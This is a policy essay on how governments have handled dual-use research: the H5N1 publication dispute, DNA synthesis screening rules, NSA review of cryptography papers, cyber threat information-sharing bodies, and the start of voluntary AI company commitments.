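In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. That year, Australian researchers also reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The US National Academies asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to consider how to keep such research from helping terrorists. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is usually called the Fink report.

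The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, including making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen spread more easily, and changing which species it could infect. It wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing. University committees that already checked recombinant DNA work would examine proposals, and journal editors would examine papers. The committee also recommended lasting contact between biologists and the security and law-enforcement agencies, and a national board to advise on the hard cases.

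The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting members from fields that include microbiology, public health, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Fifteen federal agencies also send non-voting representatives. The members need security clearances to hear classified briefings, so they can in principle weigh a scientific result against secret intelligence.

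The board can only give advice. Its recommendations go to the director of NIH and the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), as NSABB (2012) said in a press statement. It has no legal power to block a publication or order changes to it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* found that the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011.

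### Two papers on bird flu

The wait ended with a case involving H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The virus did not spread from person to person, and scientists were unsure whether it could evolve to do so.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a flu strain that could spread between ferrets, the animals that flu researchers most often use to represent humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done similar work. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

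Accounts differ on who brought the papers to the NSABB. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the journals' editors did, while *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies* says US officials did. Either way, the board first saw the work when the viruses already existed and the papers were awaiting publication. Government testers are in much the same position when they receive an AI model a few weeks before its release.

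In December 2011 the board unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full. It said the journals could print the findings but should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The members thought the benefits for vaccines and bird monitoring did not justify the risk. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need to know should still have access to the details.

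The advice therefore depended on a system for sharing the details with people such as health officials in countries where the virus was circulating. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, deliver the information securely and prevent recipients from passing it on. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, who said there was no good international mechanism for this and "no agency was willing to take it on".

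Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government was normally supposed to either classify federally funded basic research or leave it unrestricted. Officials had no ready category for a paper that a flu laboratory in Hanoi could read but the general public could not. Classifying the papers would have excluded most of the foreign health officials the board wanted to reach.

In January 2012, while officials looked for a solution, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this type of research and later extended it to about a year. In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought experts to Geneva, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Afterwards, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review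 them again.

### The closed meeting of March 2012

The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members read the revised papers, discussed them with the authors, and heard from flu experts, health officials, journal editors and security specialists. The meeting included a classified briefing. The members then considered each paper separately.

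- **Kawaoka's paper.** The board unanimously recommended publishing it in full. Even the members who were most worried about Fouchier's work thought this paper less dangerous, because Kawaoka had used less virulent strains.
- **Fouchier's paper.** By 12 votes to 6, the board recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. Fouchier was not to add any information that would let someone make a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between mammals.

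Both sides had read the same manuscript and questioned Fouchier, but they disagreed about what he had made. The majority believed his mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne. The minority believed the viruses spread through the air and seemed as pathogenic as the original strain, which was known to be deadly to people. They called the paper "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to misuse it.

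They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in animals and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The minority answered that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so officials looking for the laboratory mutations could miss others that mattered more. The minority added that existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

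All the members agreed that the government badly needed a way to share sensitive research with selected people. Without one, they had little choice but to release Fouchier's details to everyone or withhold them from people who might use them to prevent a pandemic.

The US government accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government was more forceful. It treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export of sensitive technology and required Fouchier to obtain a licence before submitting the final version.

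### Osterholm's complaint and the case for the reversal

Michael Osterholm, a University of Minnesota epidemiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, believed that NIH had planned the March meeting to produce a vote for publication. He made this complaint in a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, and the letter leaked within two weeks of the vote. CIDRAP News, which is published by the research centre Osterholm directs, described the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012).

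Osterholm complained that the experts who explained the technology did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the board's decision would affect their own labs. He also said that nobody working on frontline H5N1 control had spoken, although the authors claimed that publication would help such people. He called the classified briefing incomplete and "useless" because the officials had not discussed irresponsible scientists who might repeat the experiments without proper precautions. According to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 Flu Continues*, he did not accuse the government of a "sinister motive", but he thought officials had mainly wanted a way out of a difficult situation.

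Patterson replied on 25 April that the board's task had been to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the originals. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), NIH had sent the draft agenda to members eight days before the meeting, and she could find no comments from Osterholm. She added that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented the people who monitor and control the virus.

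Osterholm's complaint about the experts' interests seems the hardest to dismiss. Patterson answered that the board's own members were impartial experts. That is a reasonable defence of the people who voted, but the people who briefed them still had a conflict of interest. She had a better answer to his complaint about the agenda, since he had a chance to object before the meeting. Outsiders can't tell who was right about the classified briefing. Patterson said many members had found it "thorough and helpful", but she was not allowed to discuss its contents.

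The board also had good reasons to reverse its position. It had received new data and clearer papers, and advisers should change their minds for such reasons. Withholding the details could also have made it harder to track H5N1, which required cooperation from the countries where it was common. Patterson warned that these countries might think the United States was keeping vital health information from the people most at risk.

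Berns's comments partly support Osterholm. He said that the failure to make redaction work had contributed to the members' change of mind, which suggests that they were not judging only the danger of the papers. But the lack of a safe way to share the withheld information was a real problem regardless of who wrote the agenda, and it made the advice to withhold hard to sustain.

Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against Fouchier's paper, thought Osterholm had raised valid points. Two years later, she wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use biology research.

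The board concluded that officials should identify dangerous research early instead of waiting for a finished manuscript. Just before the March meeting, the government issued a policy for reviewing certain federally funded projects while they were under way. In July 2026 the White House went further and issued a policy for stopping some high-risk research altogether. The policy defines two categories of such work and limits federal funding for them. Jones Day (2026) noted that the White House acknowledges the need for further legislation to stop all such dangerous research, including work the government does not fund.

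### How a DNA supplier screens an order

Officials can also intervene when a written genetic sequence is made into DNA. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. A scientist submits the sequence online, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Someone who wants to build a virus from published information may need to place such an order, so suppliers can notice a problem that nobody else would see.

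In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening method, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Details vary between companies, but a typical order goes through these steps.

1. The supplier checks who the customer is and where he or she works.
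2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If it finds a match, a specialist considers whether the sequence is really a concern. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones.
4. The supplier asks the customer and the institution what the DNA is for.
5. The supplier then decides whether to make the order. If its questions have not resolved the concern, it contacts the FBI.

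Suppose a vaccine researcher at a university orders part of a gene from a dangerous virus. The software will probably flag the order, but the supplier can confirm the researcher's job and project and ship the DNA. If the customer gives a false address or cannot explain the purpose, the supplier should refuse the order and call the FBI, usually through the coordinator for weapons of mass destruction at the nearest field office. An agent can then find out whether the customer has a criminal record or has aroused suspicion elsewhere, which the supplier cannot do.

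The supplier needs this help because it usually sees only one order. The FBI would not know about the order unless the supplier called. A DNA supplier has an advantage over a company that sells access to a chatbot, because the supplier has time to ask questions before shipping an order.

Screening software has trouble with sequences unlike any in its database. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he therefore calls for better software as well as compulsory screening.

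### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in November 2009, the same year the suppliers formed their consortium. It was the first federal guidance for companies that sell the two-stranded form of DNA found in cells. HHS issued the final version in 2010 as voluntary best practice, and the consortium built its standards on it.

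In 2023 HHS replaced this guidance with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which covers RNA as well as DNA and advises customers as well as suppliers. It also addresses the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let scientists produce DNA in their own laboratories. A scientist who has one can avoid suppliers, so the machine itself has to do the screening.

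Suppliers had reasons to skip voluntary screening, which costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. Gammack points out that those who skip it may win the business, and he calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". INPO's member companies, which belonged to the nuclear industry's inspection body, had much less reason to worry about losing customers to a careless rival.

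In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy tried to change the incentives with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which followed from President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy DNA and DNA synthesisers only from companies that followed the framework. Companies would attest that they screened orders and customers, kept records, protected their data and reported suspicious orders to the FBI, according to the forum summary *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. Laboratories and universities could thus put commercial pressure on suppliers without a new law.

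On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on the safety and security of biological research that directed agencies to revise or replace the nucleic acid synthesis screening framework. ASPR, the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, said on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that it would update the page when the new version was ready. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) observed that the delay left suppliers uncertain about what the government would eventually require.

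In June 2026, scientists, former officials and executives published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. These three had an interest in the proposal beyond public safety, because the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers instead of AI developers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* noted. Screening can still be worthwhile, since a dangerous design has to be made into a physical molecule before it can infect anyone.

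The White House issued its replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes several important changes.

- **Approved suppliers.** Scientists with federal life-science money must buy from certified companies, which have to check every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
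- **Independent testing.** NIST will verify the screening software and try to defeat it. Under the 2024 framework, companies largely vouched for themselves.
- **Reports to the FBI.** Suppliers will still report concerns they cannot resolve. The operators of screening software will now also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- **Penalties.** A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

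The change in reporting may be one of the most significant. Until now, a supplier could talk to the customer first and call the FBI only if it was still worried. If the operators report every flagged order, the FBI may be able to link suspicious requests made to different suppliers, but it will also receive the names of many researchers who have done nothing wrong. NIST has not yet standardised the procedures, so it is too early to say how many innocent customers will be reported.

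The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and some biosecurity experts have already identified gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quoted Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomed the policy but worried that people could avoid screening by ordering shorter pieces of DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it covers only new synthesisers, not the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would have enough money for the work.

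The policy does not cover customers who take no federal money. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but a company that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for it. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the requirement to the whole American market. Several large suppliers support such a law, which would also make their cheaper competitors pay for screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists risks Congress has to manage, including regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules.

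American rules also cannot bind every supplier. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, and a customer refused in one country can try a supplier in another. Hopkins thinks foreign companies may adopt screening anyway if they need it to sell to Americans. This would have much less effect on suppliers that do not depend on American customers.

### The FBI and amateur biologists

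A call to the FBI works best if the caller already knows someone there, so from the late 2000s the bureau tried to build relationships with people who rarely dealt with security officials. These included students and the amateur biologists who were setting up shared laboratories in garages and rented rooms.

Many amateurs had reason to be wary. In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, called the emergency services when his wife died of heart failure. The responders noticed laboratory equipment and bacteria that he used in his art, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

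The bureau's outreach was partly meant to avoid repeating this kind of mistake. FBI agents attended the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which student teams build new biological systems, and the bureau became a sponsor. Agents talked to the students about misuse and told them whom to call if they saw something suspicious. In 2012 the FBI also paid for amateur biologists from several countries to attend a workshop in California.

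The agents learned what an ordinary community laboratory looked like, which made them less likely to mistake one for a weapons factory. The amateurs got a named contact who could explain their hobby to a worried local police officer. The agents also hoped that members would notice dangerous behaviour in their own groups before an outsider could.

Critics objected that the FBI's outreach mixed help with surveillance. An agent who offered safety advice also learned who the amateurs were and what they were working on, and asked them to watch one another. Some European amateurs were especially suspicious because the FBI had no authority over their laboratories but invited them to meetings and paid their fares. The informality of the talks made them friendly, but it also left participants with no clear agreement on what the bureau could record or how it could later use the information.

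The FBI could reasonably answer that it would have to investigate a tip about a home laboratory anyway, and that an agent who had visited one would probably investigate more effectively. But agents could not promise to overlook evidence of a crime. A student who told an agent about a friend's odd experiment could not know beforehand whether the conversation would bring reassurance or start an investigation.

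## What do cryptography and cyber defence add to these precedents?

Someone building a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and someone misusing a virus has to obtain its DNA and grow it. Someone using an encryption method or a flaw in common software needs almost nothing beyond a description of it and a computer, and can easily send that description to a thousand other people. University researchers and companies also produce most of this knowledge, so the government often hears about it after they do. AI models have the same features, but a developer can keep control of a model by holding it on its own servers, which a researcher can't do with a published paper.

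The NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it may want either to repair a weakness or to use it. An AI company that reports a weakness, as several did with encryption in December 2026, cannot be sure which the agency will do.

### The quarrel over academic cryptography

Until the 1970s, most serious American research on codes took place in secret inside the government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that others were tapping. They had not seen any classified work. The NSA still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history the agency released decades later.

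In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium on the subject. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the letter, in which Meyer gave only his home address and warned that the speakers and the IEEE might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976.

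His warning was plausible because the export rules covered technical data as well as machines. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that officials could treat a talk inside the United States as an export if foreigners could attend. The IEEE went ahead anyway, and Hellman's group presented its work at Cornell University on 10 October, according to Stanford CIS. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would defend the speakers if the government sued, but it took no action.

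Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* also recommended that Congress clarify the government's proper role in public research on codes. But the speakers at Cornell could not tell whose views Meyer represented, so his private letter worried them almost as much as an official one would have.

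The same month, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order, the kind that had held up Keith Brueckner's fusion patent. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his device to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason, end date or way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After widespread protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

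Inman then argued his case in public, which was unusual for an NSA director. He asked for a dialogue with academics in an interview with *Science* in October 1978 and repeated his concerns in a speech the following January. He had less power over academics than he wanted. According to a Stanford Magazine article quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014), Inman first sought a law on cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act, but his bill was "dead on arrival".

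The NSA had serious reasons for concern. Foreign governments might use published papers to make codes the agency could not break, find weaknesses in their own codes, or attack American ones. Some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030, so one discovery could shorten the life of machines the government expected to use for decades. But Wallerstein pointed out that businesses needed strong encryption to prevent fraud and sabotage, and that too much secrecy could therefore also harm national security.

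### A dispute over research grants

The NSA could also influence cryptography through research funding. In 1977 two of its representatives visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities. An NSF official agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals on cryptography but said the foundation would not accept unexplained objections. NSF lawyers had already looked for a law giving the NSA sole authority to fund cryptography research and found none.

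In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. He said publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security and suggested that both men ask the NSA for money instead. The story reached the front page of *The New York Times* on 27 August. Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that mathematicians had been free from this kind of restraint until then.

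The NSF funded both men but added a condition to Adleman's grant. He had to tell the foundation about any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The university and the foundation negotiated different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

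MIT's practice suggests that many researchers were willing to let the NSA read their work. They objected mainly to giving the agency a say over whether they could publish it or who paid for it. The NSA later began its own unclassified grants programme, which NSF's director had suggested in 1978.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. They looked for a way to address the NSA's concerns without unduly restricting research or free speech.

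The Public Cryptography Study Group first considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers. It rejected this idea partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They had neither sought nor received security clearances, so they accepted the need for some secrecy only as a working assumption. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) proposed a trial of such a system.

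1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and decide which areas of research to cover.
2. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explain them "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the president's science adviser would appoint three.
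5. The author and the journal could still ignore the advice.

Gregory Breit's committee had asked physicists to judge other physicists' papers during a war, whereas in the cryptography scheme the agency that wanted secrecy did the reviewing. The appeals committee was a partial remedy because the NSA's appointees would be in the minority, but the science adviser and the NSA's director worked for the same president.

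Davida was the only member of the group to reject the proposal. In a minority report, he argued that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge that someone could apply directly to a working code. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as proof that it needed controls. His own secrecy order gave him good reason for these fears. Congress did not make review compulsory, but it is hard to tell whether the voluntary scheme reduced the chance of such a law or only the need for one.

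By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It identified a national-security problem in two of them, and Wallerstein says everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. Fewer than 100 papers on cryptography appeared each year, so the scheme covered a considerable share of the field. But the two cases may understate the problem. An author with a dangerous result could publish it without telling the NSA, and outsiders without clearances could not check whether the agency had judged the papers correctly.

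The NSA itself was not entirely satisfied, because authors sent papers to the agency and to journals at the same time, and a breakthrough could reach other experts before the NSA had finished reading about it. Agency officials thought this would become more likely as companies took an interest in cryptography and more researchers entered the field.

Wallerstein thought the scheme would be hard to copy because cryptography had very few troublesome papers, one agency that understood the subject well, and a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. Frontier AI also has few participants, but it meets the other two conditions less well. A general-purpose model can raise questions about biology, nuclear weapons and computer security in the same week, and no single agency has expertise in all three.

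The scheme seems to have faded during the 1980s as more people worked on cryptography in companies and abroad, where they had no particular reason to ask the NSA's opinion. In 1989 Xerox voluntarily sent the agency a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a copy had already reached John Gilmore, a programmer and free-speech campaigner, who posted it on an internet discussion group. One outsider with a copy was able to make the paper public even though its author, his employer and the agency had all cooperated.

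### Standing channels for cyber defence

The Public Cryptography Study Group dealt with what researchers would publish. In cyber defence, officials more often want information from companies, such as how an attacker broke in, and companies want to know what the intelligence agencies have seen. US officials have built several permanent channels for exchanging this information.

The oldest is the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which Ronald Reagan created in September 1982. The government had long relied on one company, AT&T, to keep its communications working in an emergency, but AT&T had just agreed to break itself up to settle an antitrust case. Reagan therefore appointed up to 30 senior executives from telephone, computer and defence companies to advise him. Their early work led to a coordinating centre where company staff and officials worked together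 and could arrange repairs after a disaster. The committee falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which requires many outside advisers to meet in public, but the committee can close sessions on classified matters.

Information sharing and analysis centres work at a lower level and deal with daily threats. President Bill Clinton encouraged industries to form them in 1998, and banks opened one of the first the following year. Members run and pay for most of them. A bank that notices a suspicious message can report it to the centre, whose analysts remove the bank's name and warn the other members. A colour code shows recipients how widely they may share a warning. For example, WaterISAC, the water industry's centre, marked its notice to water companies about a new federal programme, *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*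 (2026), "TLP:CLEAR", meaning that anyone could share it.

The Enduring Security Framework was designed for problems that the government could not describe in such a notice. The Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the heads of large technology companies launched it in 2009. Executives with security clearances hear classified briefings about a threat, and their companies then work with the NSA and other agencies on a solution. In one early project, government experts knew about a threat to the basic software that starts a computer, but only the manufacturers could change the machines. Manufacturers including Dell and HP improved the software's protection.

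This method depends heavily on the people who hold clearances. An executive who learns why the government wants a change is not allowed to tell an uncleared engineer the reason, so the company may make the change on trust. Cleared people are also few compared with the size of the industries they represent. CISA, which is part of DHS, maintained 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

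### The end of CIPAC and its replacement

Much of this work relied on the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS established in 2006. Under CIPAC, companies in each sector, such as electricity or water, formed one coordinating council and the agencies responsible for that sector formed another. The two councils met to discuss threats and plan for emergencies. The Enduring Security Framework also operated under CIPAC's authority.

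CIPAC's main legal advantage was its exemption from FACA. Without the exemption, a group of companies that regularly gave agencies joint advice might have to announce its meetings and let the public attend. Power companies would be unlikely to discuss an unrepaired weakness under those conditions. CIPAC was created under the Homeland Security Act, which lets the department's secretary create advisory bodies and exempt them from FACA. That made CIPAC easy to set up, but it also let a later secretary abolish it without asking Congress.

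In November 2024, CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) announced that CIPAC would continue. The Trump administration ended it four months later. According to Smart Cities Dive, officials gave little explanation beyond vague statements that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats. Industry representatives told the outlet that companies in their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. The representatives had an interest in restoring closed meetings, but their account is plausible because their lawyers could no longer point to an exemption.

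The replacement came more than a year later, on 30 June 2026, when DHS announced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which CISA manages. It keeps the sector councils and adds councils for regions, for problems that affect several sectors, and for industries that do not fit into one sector. Cloud providers and data-centre operators could use the last type. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that DHS authorised the system for two years and that the secretary can extend it.

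ANCHOR-CI is exempt from FACA, as CIPAC's councils were, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presented the exemption as a key difference. The bigger change is who controls membership. CIPAC's industry councils largely chose their own members and leaders. CISA must now approve both, and its director can appoint additional participants. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who runs an industry group, wrote in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that this might make the councils more consistent but could also weaken the independence that made companies willing to speak candidly. She noted that DHS had not yet published rules on ethics, membership lists or record-keeping. Those rules matter more for a body that meets in private, because outsiders have few other ways to find out who advised the government.

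Companies also complain that ANCHOR-CI offers too little legal protection. Errol Weiss of the health sector's information-sharing centre told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had relied on CIPAC's protections to discuss sensitive weaknesses. Many exchanges now rely mainly on a separate law for protection, which Congress keeps allowing to expire.

### Legal protection for companies that share

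A company that discovers an attack has several reasons to keep quiet. Customers may sue if a warning it shares contains their data, and competitors who discuss their security may appear to be colluding. A regulator may also use the company's report against it. Congress addressed these concerns in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency with the same initials, CISA.

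The act covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details that help identify an attack or a security weakness, and "defensive measures" against them. A company that shares this information voluntarily and follows the act's rules receives four main protections.

- Nobody can successfully sue the company for sharing the information. In return, it must first remove personal details that it knows are not directly related to the threat.
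- Competitors can exchange the information without breaking antitrust law. They still may not fix prices or divide up a market.
- The government must withhold the information from people who file public-records requests, and the company keeps its trade-secret rights.
- Agencies may not use the information to punish the company's lawful activities, although it may help them write new rules on cyber security.

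The last protection directly addresses the problem an AI developer faces when the official asking for information may become its inspector. But the act is about threats to computer systems. A developer whose model discovers a flaw in a web browser could probably share the flaw under the act, but would have a much weaker claim to protection when reporting that its model explains how to grow a pathogen.

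Congress wrote the act to last ten years, until 30 September 2025. It lapsed during the government shutdown that followed and again in early 2026, before lawmakers extended it to 30 September 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). In August and September the two chambers passed another temporary extension, to 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that the December deadline still stood.

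A longer renewal has support in both parties. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House put an extension to 2035 and a definition of AI in its annual defence bill, and that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the extension. The Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill because a July vote to start had failed for unrelated reasons. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, also insists that any long renewal include a free-speech provision.

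The uncertainty also affects newer programmes. Industry groups told House leaders that the Treasury's AI cyber-security clearinghouse, which began in June 2026, depends on the act's protections. A company lawyer would find it hard to recommend a long-term sharing agreement if the law it relies on may expire in a few weeks.

### The fall in automated sharing

DHS set up Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 so that companies and agencies could exchange threat indicators by computer, almost immediately and at no charge. A company might submit the internet address an attack came from, and other participants' computers could then block it. Running the system costs CISA an average of about $1 million a month.

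In 2024 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants had fallen from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%. According to The Record, the auditors said this was mainly because a federal agency had stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns and because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.

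The inspector general's follow-up in 2025 has figures for each year. The totals for information shared include defensive measures.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 17 | 71 |
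| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 18 | 87 |

Participation and the volume of shared information fell at different times. About half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but the amount of information fell by less than a fifth. Few participants left the next year, but one of them was the federal agency, which had been sharing about 9 million items, and the total collapsed. A recruitment campaign might have helped with the loss of participants, but it would have done little about the loss of information unless CISA had found another contributor of that size or resolved the agency's security concerns.

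The recovery in 2024 was just as fragile because it depended on one cybersecurity company. The company joined in March and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, supplying 83% of the one for federal agencies and 89% of the one for all participants. Without it, the year's total would have been at most a little over 2 million.

Large totals also do not guarantee useful warnings. In an earlier audit of the system's busiest period, DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving information quality, even though more participants had joined. For the 2025 report, the auditors contacted 135 organisations, but only 10 gave feedback, and none was a federal agency. The private participants who responded called the system useful and effective, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer.

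The act's legal protections were in force throughout these years but were not enough to keep companies in the system. This weakens, but does not refute, the business associations' claim that fast sharing depends on legal certainty. Companies can also share through their sector's centre or directly with one another, and the auditors did not count those exchanges. Companies may need a lawyer's approval before they share anything, but they also need to receive something useful in return.

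A voluntary channel with AI developers would probably be even more concentrated, because there are so few of them. If one of three or four leading companies withdrew, officials could lose information about a large part of the field in a day, even though the number of companies taking part would hardly change.

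## How are talks with AI developers set up today?

The US government's channels with AI developers are much newer than those for nuclear power or cyber defence, and officials have rebuilt them several times since 2023. CAISI tests models under agreements with five companies. Under the executive order of June 2026, the NSA helps decide which models need special handling before release. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, follows up on the promises in the White House Accord and is designing a system for reporting incidents. All three arrangements depend on executive decisions and voluntary cooperation rather than on a law written for the purpose.

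### From promises to testing agreements

In May 2023, President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House held a further meeting on cyber threats at the companies' request. On 21 July, the four companies and Amazon, Inflection and Meta agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their models for security before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information with governments about managing the risks, including attempts to get round safeguards. They did not promise to let government staff test anything, and the document named no office to receive the information.

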